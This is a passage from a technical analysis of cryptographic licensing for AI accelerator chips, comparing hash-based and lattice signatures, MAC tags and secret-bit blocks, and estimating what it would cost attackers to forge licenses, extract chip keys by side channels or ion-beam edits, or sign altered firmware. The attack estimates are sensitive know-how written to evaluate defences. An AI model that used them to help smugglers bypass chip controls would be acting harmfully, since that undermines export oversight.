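The other three schemes rely on a hash function being hard to run backwards. Suppose the issuer picks a secret value, hashes it 15 times and publishes the result. To sign the digit 6, the issuer reveals the value after six hashes. The chip hashes that value nine more times and checks that the result matches the published one.

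A 256-bit hash of a license can be written as 64 digits from 0 to 15, so signing it takes 64 such chains, one per digit. With these chains alone, a forger could change a 6 to a 7 by hashing once more. Three more chains therefore sign a checksum that falls when any digit rises, and a forger would have to run a hash backwards to lower it.

Each set of chains can safely sign only one license, because a second signature reveals values that a forger could combine with those from the first. LMS and XMSS therefore join many one-time keys in a hash tree. The issuer hashes the public keys in pairs, then does the same with the results until one value remains. This value, the root, serves as the verification key. A tree with 20 levels covers about a million one-time keys.

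The issuer has to keep a reliable record of which one-time keys it has used. *AMORT-V1* (Das, Agendia and colleagues, 2026), a study of industrial controllers, cites an earlier test in which saving this record before each signature limited the system to 217 signatures a second. Petrie's advice to keep several backups of the license-signing key is also dangerous with these signatures. If an issuer restored a month-old backup, it would reuse a month's worth of one-time keys, and an attacker who had collected licenses from both periods might be able to forge new ones. NIST's rules for LMS and XMSS forbid exporting the private key from its hardware module, so an issuer that wants a spare has to set up separate trees in separate modules.

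SLH-DSA needs no such record because it has so many keys that the issuer can pick one at random each time, and its lowest layer tolerates an occasional repeat. But its signatures are larger, and signing is slow. The standard's parameters imply that one signature with SLH-DSA-128s, the smallest version, takes about two million hash computations.

Grover's algorithm, a general search method for quantum computers, works on hash functions. It would reduce an attack on SLH-DSA-128s from 2^128 guesses to about 2^64 steps. At an optimistic one microsecond per step, a single machine would need almost 600,000 years.

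### The load for a chip with 1,000 security blocks

If every security block gets its own signature, the published sizes give these totals for one renewal of one chip:

| Scheme | Verification key | Signature | 1,000 signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA, 256-bit curve | 64 bytes | 64 bytes | 64 kB |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 bytes | 2,420 bytes | 2.4 MB |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes | 4.6 MB |
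| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 bytes | 7,856 bytes | 7.9 MB |
| LMS, 20 levels, shortest signatures with 32-byte hashes | 56 bytes | 1,772 bytes | 1.8 MB |
| XMSS, 20 levels | 68 bytes | 2,820 bytes | 2.8 MB |

A connected data center could handle even the largest of these. With SLH-DSA-128s and two renewals a day, 10,000 chips would receive 157 gigabytes a day, or about 15 megabits a second. An isolated site would have to bring in 79 gigabytes on a drive for each renewal.

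SLH-DSA would require more computation from the issuer. A million chips with a thousand blocks each need about 23,000 signatures a second, which would take around 46 billion hash computations a second. If one processor core does ten million a second, the issuer would need about 4,600 cores.

The firmware design avoids the problem because each chip needs only one signature per license. With ML-DSA-44, an offline license token would grow from about 100 bytes to about 2.5 kilobytes, so the tokens for 10,000 chips would take up 25 megabytes instead of 1 megabyte.

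### One signature for all the nonces

Security blocks can also share a signature. The issuer arranges a chip's nonces in a hash tree and signs only the root. Ten levels are enough for 1,024 nonces. Each block receives the signature and the ten hashes it needs to compute the root from its own nonce. If the result matches the signed root, the issuer approved that nonce.

Ten hashes are 320 bytes, so sending ten for each of the 1,000 blocks, along with one signature, takes 322 kilobytes with ML-DSA-44 or 328 with SLH-DSA-128s. The chip's controller already has the nonces, so it could build the tree itself, and the issuer would then send only the signature, which is 2.4 or 7.9 kilobytes. The controller still wouldn't have to be secure, because a wrong hash wouldn't produce the signed root.

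The controller could also send less data off the chip, only the 32-byte root instead of 16 kilobytes of nonces. For 10,000 chips, that would reduce each renewal from 160 megabytes to 320 kilobytes, which leaves much less room to smuggle out data.

But you can't tell from a root how many nonces it covers. An owner could build a taller tree that included the nonces of a smuggler's chips and get them all approved with one signature. To prevent this, the blocks should reject any license with more than ten hashes. Even then, a chip with 1,000 blocks would leave 24 of its tree's 1,024 places unused. An owner of 10,000 approved chips could use those places to license another 240 chips, so it would be better to put 1,024 blocks on each chip.

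An issuer that licenses a million chips with one signature per chip has to produce only 23 signatures a second. About five processor cores could do that with SLH-DSA, and the rate is well below the 217 a second in the test of stateful signatures.

Das and colleagues tested a similar arrangement on a network of seven Raspberry Pi 5 computers, in which a controller collected status reports and periodically signed the root of a tree. Signing every report with ML-DSA instead took the controller 90 times as much work, and 878 times as much when it also had to save a permanent record. Their system authenticates reports, not licenses, but it saves work in the same way, by using one signature to cover many messages.

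### What the chip needs to check a signature

The tree doesn't make the security blocks smaller, because each block still has to check the signature on the root. A single shared checker would save space, but an attacker could then unlock the whole chip by defeating that checker or faking its output.

Memory takes up a large share of the transistors needed for ML-DSA. An ML-DSA-44 signature contains 19,360 bits. At six transistors per bit, storing it takes about 116,000 transistors, almost three times what Petrie allows for an entire block. Reading the signature in pieces wouldn't help, because the block would still need to store four running totals of 256 numbers each, which take up even more space than the signature. If a complete block needed half a million transistors, 1,000 blocks would use about 0.6% of an H100's transistors and 10,000 would use about 6%.

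A circuit block that checks SLH-DSA signatures can discard each part of the signature after using it. The block needs a 32-byte key, a little working memory and a hash circuit. A compact circuit for SHA-256, a common hash function, takes roughly 10,000 gates, or 40,000 transistors. Checking one SLH-DSA-128s signature takes about 2,100 hash computations on average. At a thousand clock cycles per hash and a clock speed of 100 megahertz, the check takes around 21 milliseconds. The complete block might be about as large as Wenger and Hutter's circuits for checking elliptic-curve signatures.

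These estimates come from the standards' parameters, and a finished circuit could be considerably larger. But they suggest that SLH-DSA, which has the largest signatures, may need the smallest checker. Signature size hardly matters once the security blocks share a signature, so SLH-DSA looks like the better fit for them. ML-DSA would suit the firmware design, where one processor checks one signature.

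Chip makers already have a public design for post-quantum secure boot. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started Caliptra, an open-source circuit that checks a data-center chip's firmware at startup. Its first version could check LMS signatures alongside elliptic-curve ones, and its second adds a hardware accelerator for ML-DSA. A maker could use the same accelerator to check licenses. However, makers choose whether to adopt Caliptra, so any particular AI chip on sale may not have these features.

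### Licenses from a hash chain

A chip can also check licenses without signatures, using an idea the computer scientist Leslie Lamport described in 1981 for logging in to a distant computer over an insecure line. The user logs in with a series of passwords, each of which hashes to the one before. Neither of Petrie's designs uses this idea, so the version here is an illustration, not a published proposal.

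Suppose a chip needs 100 licenses of 18 days each. The issuer picks a random 32-byte value and hashes it 100 times, and the factory stores the final result in the chip. The first license is the value after 99 hashes. The chip hashes it once, checks that the output matches the stored result and adds 18 days to its allowance. The second license is the value after 98 hashes, which the chip hashes twice. The chip uses a license counter in permanent memory to determine how many times to hash.

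The chip contains no secret, and each license is only 32 bytes long. The chip needs a hash circuit but no circuits for lattice or elliptic-curve arithmetic. Since every chip has its own hash chain, a license for one won't work on another, and an attacker can't unlock a million chips by computing one key. With a good 256-bit hash function, a quantum computer running Grover's algorithm would still need about 2^128 steps to find the next license.

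The main drawback is that the allowance per license is fixed when the factory makes the chip. An issuer that wanted both daily and monthly licenses would need two chains. The issuer also has to hold a secret for every chip. The secrets for a million chips would occupy only 32 megabytes, but a thief who copied the file could license every chip until its chain ran out. Two regulators could share control if each kept its own chain and the chip required a license from both.

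Anyone who has a later license can also compute all the earlier ones by hashing it repeatedly. If the issuer sent the tenth license first by mistake, the owner could produce the first nine. This can be convenient for an isolated site, which could receive one 32-byte value instead of ten licenses. But it doesn't make stockpiling harder, and an emergency halt would be as slow as with other offline license tokens.

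Hash chains suit the firmware design better than they suit security blocks. A block that uses random nonces can safely lose its stored data when the power goes off, but with a hash chain, that loss would make the block accept its last license again. To prevent this, each block would need its own permanent counter, or access to one that the owner couldn't alter.

### What Anthropic found in November 2026

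On November 30, 2026, the AI company Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results from unreleased Claude models. They concern ML-KEM, a standard for setting up encryption keys, and ML-DSA, a signature standard, so signatures are affected in principle. Biometric Update's *Anthropic's findings leave digital identity's post-quantum transition on track* notes that the attack doesn't affect SLH-DSA. The attack also gives no reason to doubt LMS, XMSS or hash chains, which don't use lattices either.

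The main result is a quantum algorithm that beats earlier methods only on keys far larger than anyone uses. On keys of practical size, it is "dramatically slower than the methods that already exist", according to Anthropic's statement in News' *Anthropics AI finds weak spot in future encryption* (2026). The company still called the two standards among the strongest available, but said the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices".

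The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, saw the results in advance. It found that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break ML-DSA-44, according to IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026). By comparison, Babbush and colleagues' circuits for breaking a 256-bit elliptic curve use fewer than 2^27 Toffoli gates. The new attack matters most for schemes that gain strength by using longer polynomials, whereas ML-DSA keeps its polynomials at 256 coefficients and gains strength by using more of them.

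The panel expects researchers to improve the attack soon, and it isn't certain that the improvements will stay harmless. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported that one of its researchers had used the model Mythos Preview to develop an attack on HAWK, another lattice-based signature scheme. NIST then dropped HAWK from consideration, according to Information Age's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?*. HAWK was only a candidate standard, but the case shows how quickly confidence in a newer scheme can change.

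The panel recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography because delay would prolong the use of schemes that a quantum computer could break much more easily. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* quotes the panel's further advice to choose the highest security level each application can support and to combine schemes based on different mathematics.

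Security blocks are well suited to combining signature algorithms. Petrie suggests using several on the same chip, with each block checking only one. If some blocks used ECDSA, some ML-DSA and some SLH-DSA, a forger would need to break all three to unlock the whole chip. Suppose only 100 of a chip's 1,000 blocks used SLH-DSA and a forger could forge licenses for the other 900. Fully unlocking 10,000 chips would still take a million physical edits, one per SLH-DSA block, which would take one machine 114 years at an hour per edit.

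### The government statements of December 2

The NSA called for faster migration two days after Anthropic's announcement. In the joint statement of the same day, the NSA, the White House cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said they saw no immediate and widespread threat, as Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. The agencies want organizations to hurry even though they see no emergency.

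It is less clear which discoveries the agencies meant. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reports that the joint statement refers to discoveries affecting some cryptography currently in use but doesn't say which cryptography. Cloudflare's chief executive said technology companies had been briefed on information that was not yet public, according to The Korea Times' *Why the race is on to protect encryption*. In The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026), the investor Nic Carter suggests that either the NSA is worried about lattice-based cryptography or someone has found a faster way for ordinary computers to attack RSA or elliptic curves.

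Carter's second explanation is speculation, but if true, it would be much worse for licenses signed with ECDSA, because a forger wouldn't need a quantum computer. The NSA's requirements are some evidence against the first explanation. Its advisory still specifies ML-DSA-87 for signatures at every classification level, according to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*. The agency would be unlikely to do that if it knew of a practical attack on ML-DSA.

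The advisory also warns that the algorithms in hardware roots of trust, the circuits a device relies on to check everything else, may be difficult to update during the device's life. This applies directly to security blocks, and a verification key in mask ROM is an extreme example. According to The Block, the NSA warned that buying hardware without quantum-resistant protection could lead to "costly hardware replacement".

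### Official deadlines

NIST's general timetable is in IR 8547, which it finalized in October 2026. According to Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption*, NIST will deprecate quantum-vulnerable public-key methods, including ECDSA, after 2030 and disallow them under its standards after 2035. Between those dates, an organization may still use them but must assess and accept the risk.

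Some American systems have to move sooner:

| Systems | Deadline for post-quantum signatures |
|---|---|
| New purchases for US national security systems | From January 1, 2027 |
| US federal high-value assets and high-impact systems | December 31, 2031 |
| Remaining US federal systems | 2035, depending on risk and available products |

The first date comes from the NSA's suite of approved algorithms. The other two come from a June 2026 memo by the White House budget office, which MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* summarizes. Otto says the federal deadline moved from 2035 to 2030, but the 2030 deadline is for setting up encryption keys, and agencies have until 2031 for signatures.

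These rules weren't written for chip licenses, and they don't bind a private data center abroad. They could still affect an American regulator that issued licenses, if its signing system counted as a high-value asset. If the first chips with security blocks went on sale in late 2030 and checked ECDSA signatures, NIST would deprecate their signature scheme within months. The regulator might then have to stop signing with ECDSA at the end of 2031, even though the chips would accept no other kind of signature.

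## Licenses authenticated with a secret key in each chip

A chip can check licenses without a public key if it shares a secret with the issuer. Before chip i leaves the factory, someone loads a random 256-bit key, K_i, into its permanent memory, and the issuer keeps a copy. For each license, the issuer computes a tag with a message authentication code (MAC):

tag = MAC(K_i, device ID, license ID or nonce, allowance)

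The chip repeats the calculation with its own copy of K_i and accepts the license only if the two tags match. This removes the verification key that a quantum computer would attack. But anyone who obtains K_i, from the chip or from anywhere else that stores a copy, can make licenses that the chip will accept.

### Making and checking a tag

Suppose chip 4471 has used license 12 and its owner asks for another. The issuer looks up K_4471 and writes a message with the device ID 4471, the license ID 13 and an allowance of 10^15 cycles. It then computes a tag with HMAC-SHA256, a common MAC that hashes the message together with the key, then hashes the result together with the key again. Without the second hash, SHA-256's design would let anyone who had seen a tag add data to the end of the message and compute a valid tag for the longer version.

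If each number takes eight bytes and the issuer keeps the first 16 bytes of the tag, the license is 40 bytes long. The chip still has to check the license ID and the allowance. A license copied to another chip would fail even without the device ID, since the other chip has a different key.

The chip should compare all 16 bytes of the tag before it answers. If it stopped at the first wrong byte, an attacker could time the rejections and find the tag one byte at a time, in at most 4,096 tries.

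Otherwise the attacker has to guess the whole tag. Das and colleagues, whose industrial controllers authenticate status reports with MACs, recommend 16-byte tags over 8-byte ones. The longer tag matters more for AI chips, because the owner can guess in private. If 10,000 chips each tested a million guesses a second for a year, the chance of guessing a valid 8-byte tag would be about 1.7%. For a 16-byte tag, it would be about one in 10^21.

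Tags also make it easier to supply security blocks with licenses. A renewal for 1,000 blocks takes 16 kilobytes, compared with 64 kilobytes for separate elliptic-curve signatures and 2,400 for separate ML-DSA-44 signatures. A million such chips need 23,000 licenses a second, which would be a light load. In the test by Das and colleagues, the controller spent 6.18 microseconds on each report when it served 10,000 devices. At that speed, 23,000 licenses would take about 0.14 seconds.

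### Why a quantum computer gains so little

Shor's algorithm relies on a repeating pattern that an attacker can calculate from the public verification key, Q. A chip with a MAC key has no equivalent of Q, so its owner sees only licenses and their tags. Nobody knows of a repeating pattern in HMAC that would reveal the key. Some quantum attacks related to Shor's break certain MACs, but the best known of them need a device that computes tags for a superposition of messages, which an ordinary chip or server can't do.

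That leaves Grover's algorithm, which would need about 2^128 steps to find a 256-bit key. At one microsecond per step, this would take around 10^25 years. Using a million machines would make the search only about a thousand times faster.

A 128-bit key would have a smaller margin, the same as SLH-DSA-128s, and a million machines could find it in almost 600 years. The longer key needs only 16 more bytes of storage, so a designer has little reason to use the shorter one.

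### Extracting the key from a chip

An owner who wants K_i is more likely to attack the chip than to try to break the cryptography. Petrie lists two such attacks, probing the circuit directly and measuring its power use and electromagnetic emissions while it works. The second is a side-channel attack. A circuit draws slightly different amounts of power depending on the bits it handles, and over many measurements these differences can reveal the key. The owner of a licensing chip can conveniently collect these measurements by repeatedly giving it wrong licenses and recording its power use or emissions each time it computes a tag.

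Masking can hide the key by splitting each value into random parts that the circuit processes separately. Moradi, Poschmann and colleagues applied a protection of this kind to a very small circuit for AES, the standard encryption algorithm. Their measurements showed that it improved security but left the circuit open to some sophisticated attacks.

If every chip in a batch shared one key, an attacker could grind a single chip apart, read its key under a microscope and forge licenses for all the others. This would be pointless if each chip had an independent key, because the extracted key would work only for the destroyed chip. The attacker would instead need a method that leaves the chip working, and would have to repeat it on every chip.

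If extracting the key from a chip took a day, a laboratory with 100 workbenches could extract the keys from 10,000 chips in 100 days, which a state could probably afford. If each chip instead had 1,000 security blocks with independent keys, the same laboratory would have to extract ten million keys, which would take more than 11 years at an hour per key.

The blocks' keys must also be independent of one another. If each chip stored a single secret and calculated every block's key from it at startup, an attacker who found that secret would have all 1,000 keys.

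Extracting a chip's key by measuring its power use normally leaves the chip intact, whereas a mistake while rewiring it with an ion beam can ruin it. Once attackers have the key, they can make licenses for that chip for as long as it works.

### The issuer's store of keys

The issuer needs K_i for every chip it licenses. It can generate random keys and store them in a database, or calculate each key from a single master key M, for example as K_i = HMAC(M, device ID). A thief who copied the whole database or M could make valid licenses for every chip, which cryptographers would call universal forgery.

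| | Database of random keys | Keys derived from a master key |
|---|---|---|
| Storage for a million chips | 32 megabytes, or 32 gigabytes with 1,000 blocks per chip | 32 bytes |
| What a thief can steal | Any part of the database, which exposes only those chips | The master key, which exposes every chip |
| Chips made after the theft | Safe if the thief has lost access | Exposed until the issuer changes the master key |
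| Backups | The issuer must update them as factories make new chips | One old copy is enough |
| What one extracted chip key reveals | Nothing about other chips | Nothing about other chips, if the derivation is sound |

Deriving the chip keys from a master key M doesn't let an owner who extracts one of them, such as K_4471, easily compute the others. HMAC is hard to invert, so the owner would still have to search for M, and a 256-bit master key resists Grover's algorithm as well as a 256-bit chip key does.

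A master key's main advantage is that it fits easily inside a hardware security module, which can derive a chip's key, compute the tag and release only the license. A large database of chip keys usually has to be stored outside the module, encrypted. The key that encrypts the database then works much like a master key, although a thief would also need the encrypted file.

An issuer could store a random number for each chip and derive K_i from both that number and the master key M, so that neither the database nor the master key would be enough to compute K_i. But if the issuer lost either one, it would be unable to license any chip.

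Using separate master keys for different batches of chips would also limit the damage from a theft. This is easier to arrange than separate verification keys, which are part of a security block's circuit. With secret keys, the factory already loads different data into every chip, so the issuer could use 100 or 10,000 master keys without changing the circuit.

Prepaid electricity meters already work in much this way. A customer buys a numeric token and types it into the meter, which decrypts it and adds credit. Each meter has its own key for decrypting tokens, according to the STS Association's *Decoder Key*. The STS Association's *Decoder Key Generation Algorithm (DKGA)* describes how a security module calculates that key from the meter's number, a "vending key" and several other inputs. The newest method uses HMAC-SHA256, for which the international standard, IEC (2018), specifies a 160-bit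 vending key. In LNN - Network News' *Eskom to roll out large-scale meter recoding to meet 2024 deadline*, the association's director estimated that about 70 million meters worldwide would need new codes by November 2024. They needed new codes because unique token numbers were running out, not because a key had been stolen.

The STS Association says that, to its knowledge, nobody has ever compromised its algorithms. Criminals still obtained free electricity in South Africa. Eskom (2025), the national power utility, said that someone had exploited its online vending system to generate and distribute fraudulent tokens, and that the system had physical and cybersecurity weaknesses. *Eskom makes gains in containing electricity breach* (Mawson, 2025) reports that staff had colluded with the criminals.

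Eskom responded with tighter physical access, better monitoring and weekly checks for irregular activity. By January 2026 it described vending fraud as "reduced to very low levels", according to The Citizen's *Eskom confirms no new breaches of its online vending system (OVS)*. But that September, *Eskom’s R30bn profit can’t outrun R6bn electricity theft* (Mawson, 2026) still listed illegal tokens as a cause of loss, alongside meter tampering and other theft.

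These accounts describe misuse of the system that issues tokens, which doesn't require stealing the vending key. An issuer of chip licenses would face the same danger whether it used tags or signatures. The meters are weaker evidence about key extraction, because a household has little reason to use a laboratory to extract one meter's key.

Some designs require the issuer to keep a database of chip secrets. Simpson and Schaumont's *Offline HW/SW Authentication for Reconfigurable Platforms* proposes a way to tie licensed software to one reprogrammable chip that has no network connection. The chip would contain a physical unclonable function (PUF), a circuit whose responses depend on tiny manufacturing variations. The chip doesn't need to store a key, because the PUF can regenerate its secrets whenever it has power. But nobody can calculate the responses from a master key, so the manufacturer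 has to measure them and send a list for each chip to a trusted third party.

Simpson and Schaumont used an AES circuit with a fixed key in place of the PUF, which they hadn't built. On their test chip, the two AES circuits took up more than 90% of the security module. Their design shows that offline authentication needs little more than a symmetric cipher and a secret, but the third party's list is as attractive to a thief as any other key database.

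### Who could have made the license?

Anyone who can check a MAC tag can also make one. Das and colleagues had this problem with their controllers. A controller could use a MAC to verify that a report came from a particular device, but it couldn't prove this to anyone else, because it held the same key and could have written the report itself.

The first difficulty for chip licenses is that a vendor that loads K_i could keep a copy and license the chip without the regulator. That would undermine Petrie's aim of keeping chip makers from deciding who gets a license. The regulator could tell the vendor to delete its copies but couldn't prove that the vendor had done so.

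With signatures, a treaty partner can hold the verification key and check any license file its inspectors find, without being able to make one. With tags, the partner must either trust the issuer about whether a license is genuine or hold K_i itself, which would also let it make licenses. If both governments hold K_i and inspectors find a license that neither admits to having made, each can blame the other, and the tag can't show which of them made it.

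The best response is to give each party its own key. If governments A and B each load a secret key into the chip, K_A and K_B, and the chip requires a valid tag under each key, neither government can license the chip alone, and neither has to trust the other to guard its key. Merging the two secrets into one key would be worse, because any machine that merged them to compute a tag would hold the whole key.

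The idea has a precedent in arms control. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, considers monitoring equipment that a host country and a foreign monitor must both trust, although each expects the other to cheat. Its solution chains together a separate secret-key channel for each party. Each party needs to trust only the part it contributed, and the parties can forge data only if all of them collude. The scheme can also convince an outside arbiter that the data are genuine. The protection against a lone forger is the same for chip licenses, even though the scheme's messages report what happened at a monitored site and a license sets what a chip may do.

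Three parties could form a two-of-three quorum, with three secret keys in the chip. Unlike a quorum of elliptic-curve signers, this would resist attack by a quantum computer. It would add no protection against physical extraction of the keys, since all three are in the same chip. A government outside the group still couldn't check a license.

The parties would also have to agree on how to load the keys, since whoever controlled that step could copy them. Petrie notes that third parties could trust the blocks only after a detailed investigation of their design, manufacture and key loading.

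Das and colleagues offer another remedy, in which each device adds a second tag to its reports, made with a key that only the device knows. After the controller signs a summary that commits it to those reports, the device reveals the key so that anyone can check the second tag. The check took 2.95 microseconds per report.

An issuer could do the same with licenses. The chip would check only the first tag, and inspectors would check the second. Each month, the issuer would commit to a new key for the second tags by publishing the key's hash, then reveal the key after inspectors had recorded that month's licenses. A vendor with a copy of K_i could still forge a license that let the chip run, but the second tag would be wrong. This would give inspectors evidence against the vendor, but only if they saw the forged license.

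The issuer could also provide such evidence by signing its records separately from the licenses. Benz, Tolk and Tanner (2014) describe a device for monitoring nuclear warheads that uses both secret-key and public-key methods to authenticate its data.

### Petrie's AES block

Petrie proposes adding some secret-key blocks to each chip, alongside the blocks that check signatures. Each would store a 256-bit key in antifuses and generate a random nonce as usual. The license would be the nonce encrypted under that key with AES-256, so only someone with the key could produce it. The block would check the license by encrypting the nonce too and comparing the results. Because the license would not include an allowance, each one would have to grant a fixed amount of use.

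Petrie's figure of 20 square micrometers for an AES circuit with side-channel protection on a 40-nanometer process can't be right. A simple logic gate on that process occupies a little under one square micrometer, so only about 25 would fit. AES works on 128 bits at a time, and 25 gates couldn't store that many bits.

The paper that Petrie cites is Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *A Compact AES Hardware Implementation Secure Against 1st-Order Side-Channel Attacks*. Its abstract reports at least 55% less area than the best comparable design, but gives no area in square micrometers. Other circuits suggest what the figure should be:

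| AES circuit | Gates | Approximate area at 40 nanometers |
|---|---|---|
| Petrie's figure | About 25 | 20 μm² |
| Smallest AES-128 circuit of Moradi and colleagues, before they added protection | 2,400 | 1,900 μm² |
| A typical compact AES-128 circuit with basic masking | 6,000 | 4,800 μm² |

The areas in the last two rows assume 0.8 square micrometers per gate. They are consistent with the 1,800 square micrometers of an unprotected AES circuit manufactured at 40 nanometers. Even a 55% saving on the 6,000-gate circuit would leave 2,700 gates, which would occupy about 2,200 square micrometers. Petrie's figure is therefore too small by a factor of roughly 100 to 240.

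The error has little effect on the proposal. At four transistors per gate, a 6,000-gate circuit needs 24,000 transistors. Ten thousand such circuits would use 0.3% of the transistors in an H100, and 30,000 would use 0.9%. AES-256 needs somewhat more circuitry than AES-128 because of its longer key, and each block also needs a nonce generator and an allowance counter. Each block should still need far fewer transistors than one that checks elliptic-curve signatures, which needs at least 63,000 for the signature check alone.

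The circuit's limited protection against power analysis is a more serious problem. Zhang and colleagues designed it to resist first-order attacks, which analyze one point in each power measurement at a time. It also withstood one simple kind of second-order attack, which combines two points. An attacker with better equipment and more measurements might still succeed, so a designer who expects attacks by a state may need stronger masking and a larger circuit.

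### A block without cryptography

Petrie's last design doesn't rely on any cryptographic algorithm. Each block has 10,000 random bits stored in antifuses, and the issuer keeps a copy. The block's nonce specifies 50 positions, and a valid license must contain the bits at those positions. An attacker can't use a quantum algorithm or a mathematical discovery to work out random bits that haven't been revealed.

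However, every license reveals some of the secret. Petrie therefore suggests monthly licenses for these blocks, and estimates that each block would need about 100 over five years, allowing for some restarts. At 50 bits each, they would reveal at most 5,000 bits, half of the total. An attacker would then know about 25 of the 50 bits needed to answer a new nonce. Petrie concludes that guessing the rest would take roughly 2^25 attempts, or 34 million. If the block waited a second before each attempt, that would take about a year.

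This estimate treats every nonce as average, but some will require 30 bits the attacker doesn't know and others only 15, and the attacker is far more likely to succeed when fewer bits are unknown. The attacker has a one-half chance of knowing each required bit and, if not, a one-half chance of guessing it correctly, so the chance of getting it right is 3/4. The chance of getting all 50 right is (3/4)^50, or about one in 1.8 million. If the block produces a fresh nonce after each wrong guess, the attacker needs 1.8 million attempts on average, which take about 20 days at one per second.

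Revealing half the bits is also a worst case. Random nonces would sometimes select the same bit twice, so 100 licenses would normally reveal about 39% of the bits, and a forgery would then take a little over two years on average. But an owner who planned ahead could get close to half by restarting the block each month until its nonce selected mostly new bits.

The block changes its nonce after every wrong guess. If it kept the same nonce, an attacker could restart the block until it asked for no more than 13 unknown bits, which would take about 2,100 restarts on average, and then try the combinations one by one. At one second per restart or guess, attacking one block would take about an hour and a half.

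A chip with many of these blocks would be harder to unlock than a single block. The attacker could work on 1,000 blocks at once, but the slowest would take about five months on average. The attacker could then use the chip for a month before having to start again.

To restore Petrie's margin of a year, each license must contain more bits, and the block must store more as well:

| Bits per license | Bits stored in the block | Average guesses | Time at one guess per second |
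|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10,000 | 1.8 million | 20 days |
| 60 | 12,000 | 31 million | 1 year |
| 80 | 16,000 | 9.9 billion | 310 years |
| 100 | 20,000 | 3.1 trillion | 99,000 years |

In each row, 100 licenses reveal at most half of the stored bits. If the block still stored only 10,000 bits, 100 licenses of 100 bits each could reveal the whole secret. The best license length would then be about 46 bits, which gives only 22 days.

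Going from 50 bits to 100 would therefore double the antifuses in each block. Ten thousand blocks would need 200 million antifuses, which is few compared with 80 billion transistors, although an antifuse can take up more space than an ordinary transistor. It takes about 14 bits to specify one position among 10,000 and 15 to specify one among 20,000, so the nonce would also have to grow, from roughly 700 bits to 1,500, compared with 128 in Petrie's main design.

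The issuer's database would be much larger than for MAC keys. A million chips with 1,000 blocks each would require 1.25 terabytes at 10,000 bits per block, or 2.5 terabytes at 20,000 bits. The issuer could instead store a 32-byte master key and calculate all the bits from it, but the blocks would then depend on cryptography again.

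## Where a chip with secret-key licenses still depends on public-key signatures

When a chip checks a MAC tag instead of a signature, a quantum computer can't recover the license key from the license. But the chip may still depend on public-key cryptography when the factory sends K_i to the issuer, when the chip checks its firmware, when it reports its usage, and when its owner logs in to request a license. An attacker who can't forge a tag can try to break one of those steps instead.

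### Sending K_i from the factory to the issuer

Petrie calls the keys in the secret-key blocks "pre-shared", but doesn't specify how the issuer gets its copies. Suppose the factory puts the keys for a million chips in one file, encrypts it for the issuer with RSA or an elliptic-curve method, and sends it over the internet. Someone who records the encrypted file can keep it until they have a quantum computer, then compute the issuer's private key and read all million chip keys. Cloudflare calls this a harvest-now/decrypt-later attack. It adds that the owner of a fast quantum computer might prefer reading old recordings to forging signatures, because nobody would notice the reading.

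Recording the licenses themselves is harmless, because each one works once on one chip and its tag doesn't reveal K_i. But if somebody records the key file, the issuer can't repair the damage later. Better encryption in 2030 doesn't protect a file recorded in 2028, and K_i is stored in antifuses, which nobody can rewrite.

The damage depends on how the factory and the issuer encrypt their deliveries. If every delivery uses the issuer's one long-lived public key, the attacker can decrypt every recorded file after a single calculation. If they agree on a fresh key for each delivery, the attacker has to repeat the calculation for each one. With 1,000 chips per delivery, a machine that takes 41 to 63 days per key would then expose only 6,000 to 9,000 chips a year. But if the issuer sends the factory a master key for calculating each K_i, decrypting that one message exposes every chip.

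The factory could use ML-KEM, the post-quantum standard for setting up encryption keys, together with an elliptic-curve method, so that an attacker would have to break both. It could also avoid public-key encryption. An official could carry a random 256-bit key to the factory once, and AES-256 with that key would protect all later deliveries. Or the factory could split each K_i into two random-looking parts, neither of which reveals anything about K_i on its own, and send one over the network and the other by courier.

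Petrie's block uses no cryptography itself, but it needs the same care. If the factory uses elliptic-curve encryption to send the block's 10,000 secret bits, the block's security depends on elliptic curves.

Chips already in use have no K_i. A firmware update could create one, but the chip and the issuer would have to agree on it over a connection that the owner controls. The H100 does something similar in its confidential-computing mode, which protects a customer's data from whoever runs the server. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) describes how the driver software and the chip negotiate a master secret and derive other keys from it, including HMAC keys that authenticate commands.

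Such a negotiation normally uses public-key cryptography both to agree on the secret and to prove the chip's identity. The agreement has to resist quantum computers from the first day, because anyone can record it and try to break it later. The proof of identity only has to hold during the negotiation, since nobody can impersonate the chip after it has ended.

### Forged firmware

Suppose the firmware in Petrie's 2024 design checked MAC tags. At startup, the chip would verify the maker's signature on the firmware, and the firmware would then verify the tag on the license. Someone with the firmware-signing key could sign a version that skips the tag check. A longer K_i would not prevent this, because the chip would never use it.

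Forging firmware also takes less work than forging licenses, because licenses expire, while one forged firmware file would permanently unlock every chip of the same model. If the firmware can read K_i, the forged version could copy it out, and the attacker could then make valid licenses even after someone restored the genuine firmware.

An attacker may not need to forge anything if the maker has signed a release with a security flaw. Petrie points out that a chip can run such a release indefinitely unless its owner raises the minimum version.

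Requiring a second signature on the firmware helps only if the signer would refuse to approve altered firmware. Caliptra, the open design for secure startup, can check signatures from both the maker and the device's owner, according to the CHIPS Alliance, the industry group that hosts the project. This protects an owner from unwanted updates, but a smuggler who owns the device would sign altered firmware. A signature from the license issuer would be more useful, although a quantum computer could forge both the maker's and the issuer's signatures if both used elliptic curves.

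### How current AI chips verify firmware

Nvidia's H100 and its newer Blackwell chips contain a small security processor that boots from permanent memory. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the driver sends this processor the next piece of firmware with a hash, a public key and an RSA signature that uses a key of about 3,000 bits. If the signature is valid, the processor starts the firmware, which verifies and loads the chip's main control software.

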